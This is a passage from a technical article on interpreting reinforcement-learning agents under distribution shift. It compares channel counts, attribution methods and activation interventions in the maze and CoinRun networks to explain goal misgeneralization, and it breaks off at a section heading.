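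Computing an AUROC for the channel itself would require its sums in mazes of both kinds, including sums below 30. Even then, the AUROC could stay the same while reliability fell. The detector from the previous section, which fires on 90% of "up" cases and 10% of the others, has an AUROC of 0.90 whether its reliability is 90% or 50%, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every sum fell by half in a new kind of maze, the AUROC would not change, although few sums would exceed 30 and the dense layers would receive a much weaker signal.

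Taufeeque and colleagues used AUROC to score how well individual channels in their Sokoban network predicted the movement of a box or the agent different numbers of steps ahead. Some channels had high scores up to about 10 steps ahead, others beyond that, and a third group scored close to 100% for the next move only. These scores measure how well a channel predicts what the network will do, whereas Betley's precision measures how often a channel indicates what the network should do, so a channel could predict the mouse's next move almost perfectly and still indicate the wrong one.

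Calibration applies to scores that claim to be probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for every value s,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

A researcher could convert the sum of activations into a probability by using the training-like mazes to assign every maze with a sum above 30 a 99.5% chance that the channel indicates the cheese. In the shifted mazes, this estimate would be 60.4 percentage points too high. Assigning 39.1% instead would make it calibrated on average, as would refitting a more elaborate score on new data. But because every maze above the threshold would get the same 39.1%, the corrected estimate would not help distinguish mazes where the channel indicates the cheese from those where it indicates the corner.

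A fixed threshold also has to suit the channel. Channel 7, another of the ten with the largest effects in Betley's search, has sums between about 20 and 55. A threshold of 30 would separate moderate from strong activity in channel 7, whereas in channel 121 it separates very little activity from strong activity.

### Sampling error

Each maze has at most one decision square, so every count comes from a separate random maze. The standard error of a share p among n mazes is then

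SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The figure of 39.1%, from 1,000 mazes, has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 36% to 42%. The figure of 99.5% rests on only five exceptions, so we use Wilson's interval, which is suited to rare events and runs from 98.8% to 99.8%. Random variation in which mazes were sampled therefore can't explain the fall in reliability.

The mouse moved up slightly less often in the shifted mazes. The difference was 4.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true difference probably lies between 3 and 6 points.

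Betley gives no sample size for channel 73. The 33% would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way with 1,000 samples and about 9 with 100. The drop from 98% is far larger than either margin.

All these intervals measure how much the results would vary across new sets of mazes, with the same network and channels. Another training run could produce a network with different channels, and testing this network on more mazes would not show how much the results vary between training runs.

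### A changed mix of cases or a changed relation

The two samples differ in the position of the decision square as well as the region where the cheese lies. Betley notes that the decision square is on average closer to the cheese and the corner in the training-like mazes, and that he did not control for this. If the cheese is within a few squares of the corner, the routes to both are usually the same until the last few steps. Peli and Alex, who worked on the maze study by Mini and colleagues, observe that nearly all decision squares in training lie inside the 5 by 5 region.

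The channel might therefore be reliable when the cheese is near the mouse and unreliable when it is far away, regardless of the training region. Precision would then fall in the shifted mazes only because the cheese is far away in more of them. Alternatively, the channel might be less reliable in the shifted mazes even at the same distance.

Suppose that 992 of 1,000 training-like mazes have the cheese near the decision square and 8 have it far away, while the shifted sample has 200 near and 800 far. Let the channel be right in all the near training-like mazes and in a quarter of the far ones. It is then right in 994 of the 1,000, or 99.4%. We can imagine two versions of what happens in the shifted mazes:

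- Changed mix: the channel is still right in 100% of near mazes and 25% of far ones, which makes 200 + 200 = 400 correct.
- Changed relation: the channel is right in 40% of near mazes and 40% of far ones, which makes 80 + 320 = 400 correct.

Reliability drops from 99.4% to 40% in both versions, but comparing mazes at the same distance distinguishes them. In near mazes alone, reliability stays at 100% if only the mix of distances has changed and falls to 40% if the relation has changed.

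Matching becomes awkward with several distances, because few mazes agree on all of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use weights instead. Write p(z) for how common distance z is in the training-like mazes and q(z) for how common it is in the shifted ones. Let R_P(z) and R_Q(z) be the error rates at that distance, here the share of mazes in which the channel is high and "up" does not lead to the cheese. The method compares these error rates on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to distances that are common in both samples:

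s(z) ∝ p(z)·q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

The rise in error then splits into three parts:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The outer two parts change the mix of distances while holding the relation fixed, and the middle part does the reverse.

To estimate these quantities, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell which sample a case came from. With samples of equal size, each training case gets a weight equal to the probability that it came from the new sample, and each new case gets the probability that it came from training. A case that could easily belong to either sample therefore counts for more than one that is typical of its own sample. In the example, a near training-like maze has a weight of 0.2/1.192, or 0.17, and a far one has a weight of 0.8/0.808, or 0.99. The shared distribution is about 95% near and 5% far,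 and the calculation gives:

| Part of the rise in error | Changed mix | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| From training to shared distances | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Changed relation at shared distances | 0 points | 56.6 points |
| From shared to new distances | 56.6 points | 0 points |
| Total | 59.4 points | 59.4 points |

Cai and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew what had changed. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data without education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to a changed mix of people. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged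 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the method attributed about 17 points to people unlike those in training and almost nothing to a changed relation.

The method also works on learned features. For satellite images of land use, the researchers compared ordinary training with training that makes the features look alike in the training and new images. Accuracy fell by about 7 points in both networks. The changed mix of features explained all of the loss under ordinary training, but under the other training, 5.3 points came from a changed relation between features and labels. That training had made the features harder to tell apart across the two sets of images, but the same features now went with different labels.

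For channel 121, z could be the distance from the decision square to the cheese. Betley published the scripts that generate the data but did not report a comparison at equal distances. That comparison should be feasible, because the cheese can also be a few steps from the decision square in shifted mazes.

The distance from the cheese to the corner is harder to correct for because the two samples barely overlap. In a straight line, it is at most 5.7 squares in a training-like maze and at least 5 in a shifted one. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is not valid if the samples share no cases, and an overlap this narrow would leave very few mazes to compare. Reweighting can therefore correct for the distance from the mouse to the cheese, but not for the distance from the cheese to the corner, which defines the shift.

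Some indirect evidence suggests that distance to the mouse is not the whole explanation. In a more detailed plot, Betley found that channel 121 was less likely to indicate the cheese the further the cheese was from the corner. This trend could be a side effect if cheese further from the corner was usually also further from the decision square. But in the larger set of shifted mazes that Peli and Alex analyzed, the distances between decision square and cheese explained only about 5% of the variation in the distance from cheese to corner. Their mazes varied in size and were not selected by the channel's activation, so the figure may differ in Betley's sample. The 5% figure makes a side effect less likely, but the size of the distance effect in his two tables remains unknown.

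### Distance and the mouse's choice

Distance also predicts what the mouse does over a whole game. The regression that Mini and colleagues used to predict this is a logistic one, which models the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a weighted sum of distances:

ln(P(cheese) / (1 − P(cheese))) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

The researchers ran 10,000 games and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. They repeatedly fitted a regression on three distances to 80% of these games and tested its predictions on the rest. The regression was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it made a little over a third fewer errors.

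The team started with eleven candidates: straight-line and path distances between five pairs of landmarks, and one measure of the cheese's position in the picture. On their own, six beat the baseline. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region, with 77.5% accuracy. All four distances between the decision square and the top right did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The mouse's choice seems to depend more on where the cheese is than on how far the mouse has come.

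Such regressions are hard to interpret when the distances are correlated. The path distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for variables whose weights kept the same sign as they changed the data and the set of variables. The three that did were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and both distances from the decision square to the cheese. In each case, a greater distance lowered the predicted probability of reaching the cheese. Leaving out the cheese-to-corner distance lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

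The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In a second batch of 10,000 games, Peli and Alex found that leaving it out did not make predictions worse. They are more confident about path distance because they also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to take the first step towards the cheese. Measuring the first step matters because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn at random, so it could reach the cheese less often even if its choice at the decision square stayed the same.

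An agent that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounted both by the number of steps, would have no reason to use straight-line distance. Peli and Alex therefore prefer to describe the network as a set of simpler parts whose influence on the decision depends on the situation. They acknowledge that their statistics are not rigorous and that a cleverly chosen single goal might predict the behavior as well.

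Betley's hypothesis about the final layers is similar. Several channels each favor a direction, some toward the cheese and others toward the corner, and the mouse takes the direction with the most total support. Distance could then alter the choice by changing which channels are active. The regressions are compatible with this account but can't test it because they don't include activations.

The 71.4% is compatible with Betley's counts, in which the mouse's first step was towards the cheese in at most 35.2% of shifted mazes (347 + 5 out of 1,000). He sampled only mazes of the largest size in which channel 121 was high. He also recorded the most probable move at one square, whereas Mini and colleagues recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese by the end of a game.

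### One network and two channels

The behavioral pattern extends to other networks. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on the networks trained with the cheese in regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each network. All thirteen networks were less likely to reach the cheese when it was farther from the corner and when the path to it from the decision square was longer. The straight-line distance to the decision square had a less consistent effect, with a weight of zero in three networks and the opposite sign in one. The two networks trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

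Behavioral studies have since become much broader. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to determine whether the pipeline predicts which goal an agent will pursue. It does not count how often individual channels indicate the correct action.

Nobody seems to have published counts like Betley's for a second maze network. The closest parallel is the Sokoban study, where Taufeeque and colleagues found direction channels in their main network and four others. This makes it more plausible that such channels are common in agents that move on a grid. But it gives little evidence about how the channels' reliability changes when the goal moves, because the levels in that study did not separate the intended goal from a proxy.

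The choice of channels also limits what we can conclude from the counts. Betley picked channel 121 because it differed most between two particular mazes, and he checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. The other eight channels in his top ten have provisional labels, such as "down or left" for channel 21. Some of them might follow the cheese better than channel 121 does, which would help explain why the mouse often finds the cheese. He also suspects that the maze generator makes clear direction channels more likely. In its mazes, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, so only about half of the squares are random.

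The study is a forum post that Betley wrote as his final project for a training course, and he describes it as nothing groundbreaking. The counts are simple enough to check by hand, and the fall in reliability is too large for sampling error to explain. The mouse kept going up, but the 95.1% figure doesn't measure channel 121's influence. The tables leave out mazes where the channel was low, so they don't show how often the mouse goes up without it. Channel 71 also goes with "up" and may have been active in the same mazes. Measuring channel 121's influence would take an intervention, such as setting it to zero.

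## What attribution shows when the coin is moved

Betley counted how often a channel was right. Attribution instead uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, without changing any activation. Hilton and colleagues used it to find which objects mattered to their CoinRun network. Other researchers then checked whether the explanation still held when the coin was moved.

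### Activation times gradient

Write a for the activations of one layer on a given image, and F(a) for the output that the later layers compute from them. The output can be the score of an action, but most of the CoinRun results concern the value, the critic's estimate of the chance of finishing the level. The simplest attribution for activation i is

aᵢ · ∂F/∂aᵢ.

The gradient ∂F/∂aᵢ measures how fast the output rises as the activation rises. If the readout were a weighted sum, the gradient would be the feature's weight, and multiplying it by the activation would give the feature's exact contribution.

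Most readouts are not plain sums. Suppose c is 1 when a coin feature is active, w is 1 when a wall feature is active, and the readout computes min(1, c + w), so that either feature is enough to give the full value of 1. When both are active, changing either one slightly doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero and both attributions are too.

Hilton and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

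attributionᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(α·a) dα.

They approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. With the exact integral, the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer set to zero. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the coin and the wall get 0.5 each.

The layer that Hilton and colleagues studied has 32 channels at every image position, which is a lot to inspect. To reduce the number, they computed attributions for a few thousand images and arranged them in a matrix M, with one row per position in each image and one column per channel. Because attributions can be negative, they separated the positive and negative parts of M and stacked them. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the stacked matrix as a product W·H of two matrices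 without negative entries. Each row of H is a direction across the channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position.

The researchers factored the attributions rather than the activations because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the output. Factoring the attributions favours channels whose response does affect it. To name a direction, the researchers looked at the image patches where it was strongest.

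### The coin feature on ordinary levels

One of these directions responded to coins. On ordinary levels, its attribution to the value was usually positive, while the attribution of enemies was usually negative.

Hilton and colleagues also used the method to explain errors, searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic's estimate. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Both were detection errors, and both were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

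The yellow-brown shape was next to a wall, as coins are in training. This may be a coincidence, or the feature may respond to coins beside walls rather than to coins in general. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these explanations because every coin in them is beside a wall.

The attributions are also hard to interpret because the coin and wall appear together. Some had an unexpected sign, such as a buzzsaw feature with positive attribution at one position and negative at the next. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that correlated objects were responsible. If seeing the end of the level should raise the value by 2 points, a network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

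Even readouts with identical attributions in training can differ elsewhere. The three in this table all give a value of 1 when coin and wall appear together:

| Readout | Coin's attribution beside the wall | Value with the wall alone | Value with the coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c + 0.5w | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(1, c + w) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, c + w − 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A coin with an attribution of 0.5 in training could therefore account for half, all or none of the value after the move. In the last row, the coin feature is as active as before, but without a wall its gradient is zero along the whole line.

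### What changed when the coin moved

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already moved objects to see whether an explanation followed them. They examined saliency maps, which show how strongly each region of an image affects an agent's output. In the Atari game Breakout, such maps highlight the gap that a player has opened in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at this tunnel. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighted pattern did not move with it, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. They changed the state of the game and let the game draw the image, which avoids the unnatural images produced by blurring or masking pixels.

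Atrey and colleagues also found that such checks were rare. They counted 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents, and only 3 of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

The coin experiment first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, the team applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with the coin in random places. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution to the value.

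Koch and colleagues also repeated the factorization on images from these levels. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly represented coins. On these levels, coins appeared in several features, some of which also included buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive because the network was sensitive to the coin in a way they could not identify.

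They found it clearer to plot the value over a whole level. The value may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall on the far right. The plot covers a single run of a single level.

To check that they were explaining the right behaviour, the team also ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on the modified levels. That network also went past the coin to the end of the level, unless it happened to run into the coin. So a positive attribution in training did not mean that the agent would go after a coin elsewhere. Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their own replication when the coin was in the middle of the level.

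How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it seeks the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, an agent trained in the usual way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. One picture in the paper shows the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The coin is in the left part of the image, where coins never appear in training, so the picture doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it without acting on it.

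### Weaker activation or less weight

Jacob Hilton replied to the forum post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the attribution results.

One problem was that the modified levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that show the agent's speed. This could affect the coin feature in particular, because Hilton and colleagues had found that a coin-detecting direction also responded to the speed display when the agent was moving right at full speed.

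Another was that Koch and colleagues had used the shifted images both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. If coins contribute less to the value in those images, the factorization may not pick out a coin direction, even if the original direction still exists and has some attribution. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on unmodified levels and then computing attributions on the modified ones. He also warned that the example patches show only a feature's strongest responses, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples.

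An example from language models shows how much the choice of feature directions can affect attribution. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a transcoder to explain GPT-2. A transcoder is an auxiliary network whose encoder computes feature activations and whose decoder gives each feature a direction in the model. On a prompt where the next word was "American", adapting the decoder raised the selected features' attribution to nationality words relative to other words. GPT-2 and the feature activations stayed the same, so the attributions changed only because the decoder did.

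Hilton's last point was that attribution is a product, so either factor could lower it when the coin is moved. The coin feature may be less active, which would be a change in the layers before it, or its activation may have less effect on the value, which would be a change in how the later layers respond. He guessed that both were happening and suggested checking.

A suitable test would use pairs of images from the original CoinRun that differ only in the coin's position, with the speed squares left in place. The coin direction would come from ordinary levels and stay fixed. For each image, a researcher would record the feature's activation a at the coin and its gradient g, averaged along the line from zero. With a′ and g′ for the moved coin, the change in attribution splits exactly into

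a′g′ − ag = (a′ − a)·(g + g′)/2 + (g′ − g)·(a + a′)/2.

The first term is the part due to activation and the second the part due to the readout. Suppose that the coin's attribution falls from 8 points to 2:

| What happens to the coin feature | Activation | Gradient | Due to activation | Due to readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It responds less | 4 → 1 | 2 → 2 | −6 | 0 |
| It has less effect | 4 → 4 | 2 → 0.5 | 0 | −6 |
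| Both | 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 | −3 | −3 |

The attribution alone is the same in all three rows. Splitting it into activation and average gradient is still not conclusive, because the average gradient depends on the activations along the line, including the coin feature's own. To check which part failed, the researcher could copy the feature's activation from the image with the coin at the end wall into the image with the moved coin, then run the later layers again. Detection was at fault if the value rises by about as much as the coin adds at the wall, and the readout was at fault if the value barely rises. The same test on the action scores would be more informative about behaviour, since the agent doesn't choose its moves by the value. Koch and colleagues did not report activation and gradient separately, so their results don't answer Hilton's question.

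### Checking the value and the actions directly

The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues contains another set of attribution maps, based on the gradient of the value with respect to the pixels. The signs were again hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the researchers looked only at magnitudes. The end wall had a large attribution in both training and test levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did. From these maps alone, the researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

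They then tested the outputs directly on 950 images and found that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, while the end wall mattered most. This is stronger evidence than the single run in the forum post. The test also measures something different from integrated gradients, which compare the actual image with a layer of zeros. Finding out whether the coin matters in a particular scene requires comparing that scene with and without it. For example, with the readout min(1, c + w), a coin beside the wall has an attribution of 0.5, but removing the coin doesn't change the output.

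If the actor pursued what the critic rates highly, we would expect the agent to stay near the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases. If the cases were independent, a 95% upper limit on how often it would stop is about 2.6%. The actor seems to have learned something closer to "keep moving right" than "get to the wall", even though the actor and critic share convolutional layers.

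This inference does not fully follow, because an actor that used the wall as a landmark might also walk through it. In training, the level ended at the coin, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop at a wall. The result still shows that a high value for the wall fails to predict what the agent does there, which seriously limits any explanation of behaviour based on attributions to the value.

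### Reading a policy written as a decision tree

Attribution is necessary because the path from feature to action runs through layers that nobody can read directly. A decision tree avoids this problem because it applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the results lead to an action. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained such trees as game-playing policies. The critic remained an ordinary neural network, since only the tree determines the moves.

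Marton's case study uses DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Each split in the tree tests whether a particular object is at a particular square in the agent's 3 by 3 view. The tree solved the training level, but Marton could see from its splits that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had no rule for getting around lava.

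From this he predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when he moved the goal and the lava. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but finding that out required test levels or separate explanation tools. After he retrained the tree on randomized levels, it included questions for recognising the goal and walking into it.

Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by the standard Langosco and colleagues applied in CoinRun, getting stuck is a capability failure. The tree shows exactly which move follows from each view, but whether those moves amount to pursuing a goal depends on where they lead. Marton also moved the goal and the lava together, so the test does not show how much each change contributed to the failure.

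The tree's transparency also depends on its input. DistShift gives the agent a grid of labelled objects, so the tree doesn't need to learn what lava looks like. In CoinRun, a network has to build its coin detector from pixels, and a tree given those pixels would have to split on individual colour values. Placing a tree on top of learned features would make the readout legible, but it wouldn't answer Hilton's question of whether the coin feature still responds to a moved coin.

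Researchers also can't reliably interpret a trained network by copying it into a small decision tree and reading the tree. In Marton's comparisons, the copied trees usually got much less reward than the network, so they no longer described the trained policy. The loss varied by game, and in DistShift the copied trees did about as well as the original network.

### How well attributions match measured effects

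Several attribution methods may agree with each other and still be wrong about influence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, and trained a small classifier on them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then attributed the classifier's output to the features using activation times gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides an output among its inputs according to their average contribution.

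For comparison, the researchers increased each of 116 features in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With a one-hidden-layer classifier, the rank correlations between the three attribution methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were indistinguishable from zero.

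These figures probably understate how well attribution can work. The attributions explain the added classifier, but the effects were measured on GPT-2's own output, which may depend on different features. In the CoinRun studies, the attributions at least explain one of the network's own outputs. But the value and the action are also separate outputs, and the permeable wall shows how much they can diverge.

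Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The attributions identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.792 when a clause expressing a sentiment was added, but only 0.520, close to guessing, when the word that carried the sentiment was deleted. Integrated gradients that start from zero, as in CoinRun, have this weakness because of their formula, which always gives a feature with zero activation an attribution of zero, even if the agent would have turned back for the coin had the feature been active.

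Attribution is therefore better at suggesting which features to test than at establishing what they do. In the CoinRun network, it led Hilton and colleagues to features for buzzsaws and enemies, whose importance they confirmed by editing the weights. The coin feature's positive attribution also accurately described how the value arose on ordinary levels, but it could not establish that the coin would raise the value without a wall beside it, or that the agent would go and get the coin.

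## Changing activations to test what they do

Researchers measure a feature's influence by replacing its activations partway through a run of the network. The walls, mouse and cheese stay where they are, so the correct action doesn't change. Any difference in the output must come from the replaced activations.

### Zeroing, resampling and setting values by hand

Setting a feature to zero tests whether the network's behaviour depends on it. Researchers can also resample the feature by copying its activations from a run on another image. If the two images differ but have the cheese in the same place, resampling tests whether later layers use the feature for anything besides the cheese's position. They can also set a value by hand, for example to imitate cheese in an empty corridor, which tests whether the feature alone is enough to change the action. Researchers have since used the same kinds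 of edit on robot policies.

None of these edits measures reliability, because reliability depends on which mazes activate the feature without intervention. If a researcher forces the feature to be active in every maze, its activation no longer depends on the maze.

Reliability does determine whether an edit helps the agent. Suppose the mouse is at a decision square where an "up" feature is active, and "up" leads to the cheese with probability r. Zeroing the feature shifts a probability of d from "up" to the other route. The chance of a correct move falls by d in mazes where "up" was correct and rises by d in the others, so on average it changes by

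d·(1 − r) − d·r = d·(1 − 2r).

For example, if d = 0.6 and the feature is 99.5% reliable, as channel 121 is in training-like mazes, zeroing the feature lowers performance by 59 percentage points. At the 39.1% reliability from the shifted mazes, zeroing it raises performance by 13 points, although the feature's influence is the same.

### Zeroing channel 121

Betley tested channel 121 over whole games. He generated 1,000 mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom right corner and compared the original network with a copy in which the channel was always zero. These mazes were 15 by 15 squares, because the mouse very rarely found cheese in that corner of a 25 by 25 maze.

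| | Original finds the cheese | Original misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network finds the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network misses it | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Zeroing the channel raised the success rate from 40.1% to 52.3%. Betley's four figures add up to 98%, and he does not account for the rest. Even if the missing 2% were all mazes where only the original network succeeded, the gain would fall from 12.2 points to 10.2. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the choice of mazes can't explain the gain.

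Some mazes may have switched between success and failure by luck, because the mouse picks its moves at random. Luck should add about as many successes as it removes, so it should have little effect on the overall gain.

The gain depends on where the cheese is. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so any path to the bottom right has as many steps up as down, and the mouse needs to go up only to get around walls. A path to the top right of the same maze has 14 more steps up than down. Betley chose the bottom right because a channel that often favours "up" should do more harm than good there. With the cheese at the top right, we would expect zeroing the channel to make the mouse perform worse.

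The experiment shows that channel 121 influences the mouse's moves, which the counts in mazes with a high channel could not establish. It does not show how this influence compares with that of other channels, because Betley did not report zeroing any of them alone in these mazes. When he zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in his original pair of mazes, many of the mouse's preferred moves changed, but they still led to the cheese. He concluded that the information is spread over many channels.

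### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The eleven channels that follow the cheese are about halfway through the network, well before channel 121. Mini and colleagues picked them by eye from 128 channels. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations move across the grid when the cheese moves through the maze.

They then resampled all eleven channels in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the activations came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is evidence that the later layers use these channels to locate the cheese. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the move.

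The effect looks smaller when averaged over every free square. In 30 mazes, resampling the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. About 70% of the cheese channels' average effect therefore remained when the cheese positions matched. Mini and colleagues found this reduction somewhat smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded only position. They also note that the average does not distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at important squares.

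For their edit of a single activation, they set channel 55 to 5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and the mouse often went there instead of to the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese and computed a score for the path from the start s₀ to each target square:

score = (P(a₀ | s₀) · P(a₁ | s₁) · … · P(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where aᵢ is the correct step from square sᵢ and t is the number of steps. Taking the t-th root means that a path does not score lower just for being long. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to 1.0. These are modest levels of control: at 0.695 per step, the mouse would have only a 2.6% chance of walking ten steps without any other move.

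Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also responds to cheese through channels the team had not identified.

The edits were less reliable at steering the mouse to squares far from the route to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied the eleven channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. But the unedited mouse was also less likely to go to squares far from that route, and the edits made it more likely to go to the target square at every distance from the route.

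### Does the error enter after the network has located the cheese?

One possible explanation is that the network still locates the cheese in unfamiliar mazes, and the error arises somewhere between the eleven channels and the move. Part of this is well supported. The channels follow cheese outside the training region, and copying in a different cheese position often changes the move, so the later layers receive and use this information.

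The edits to channel 55 also bypass the layers that detect cheese, because the researchers set the same value wherever the target was. The edits still had less control over the agent when the target was far from the route to the corner, so poor detection of distant cheese cannot be the whole problem.

But a pull towards the top right corner is already present at the same layer. Mini and colleagues changed a maze so that its path reached further into that corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the changed maze. Adding this difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. They made a similar vector for the cheese by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting that vector made moves towards the cheese much less likely in 100 test mazes,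 while adding it had no effect.

The network therefore has information about both the cheese and the corner halfway through its layers. The later layers may just combine the two in the way that worked in training. If so, there would be no single point where a correct cheese signal turns into a wrong one.

Some evidence also points to a problem with detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined a maze network from the same series. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In a later layer, several channels picked out the mouse, but none picked out the cheese in the same way. When the cheese was at the bottom left, a saliency map highlighted the top right strongly and the cheese only slightly, and the network gave "right" a probability of 69%.

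This evidence is weaker than the resampling results because Trim and Grayston judged a few images by eye. They also suggest that the network may need deeper layers to recognise the cheese, which would be compatible with the eleven channels.

A better test would record the eleven channels in shifted mazes where channel 121 is high. If they indicate the cheese as clearly when "up" leads to the corner as when it leads to the cheese, the difference must arise somewhere other than detection. If the signal is weaker when "up" leads to the corner, detection is part of the problem. Neither Betley nor Mini and colleagues report this comparison.

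### Removing a hazard detector from CoinRun

Researchers can also leave the activations alone and change the weights that read them. The team that found the buzzsaw feature in the CoinRun network did this to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. If v is the feature's direction across the channels, and I is the identity matrix, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖².

The edit removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction v before the next layer uses them. The team tested the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures caused by left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16%.

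The same edit to the feature for left-moving enemies raised the rate of failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can change direction. Buzzsaw failures hardly changed, at 0.36%. Each feature thus had a large and fairly specific effect on the agent's moves.

But the edited agent could still partly detect buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature therefore caused only about 39% as many additional failures as hiding the object. Repeating the edit could not raise this figure much above half without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The team edited only hazard features, so these experiments don't show how much the coin feature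 affects the agent's moves.

### When the level of activation indicates the target

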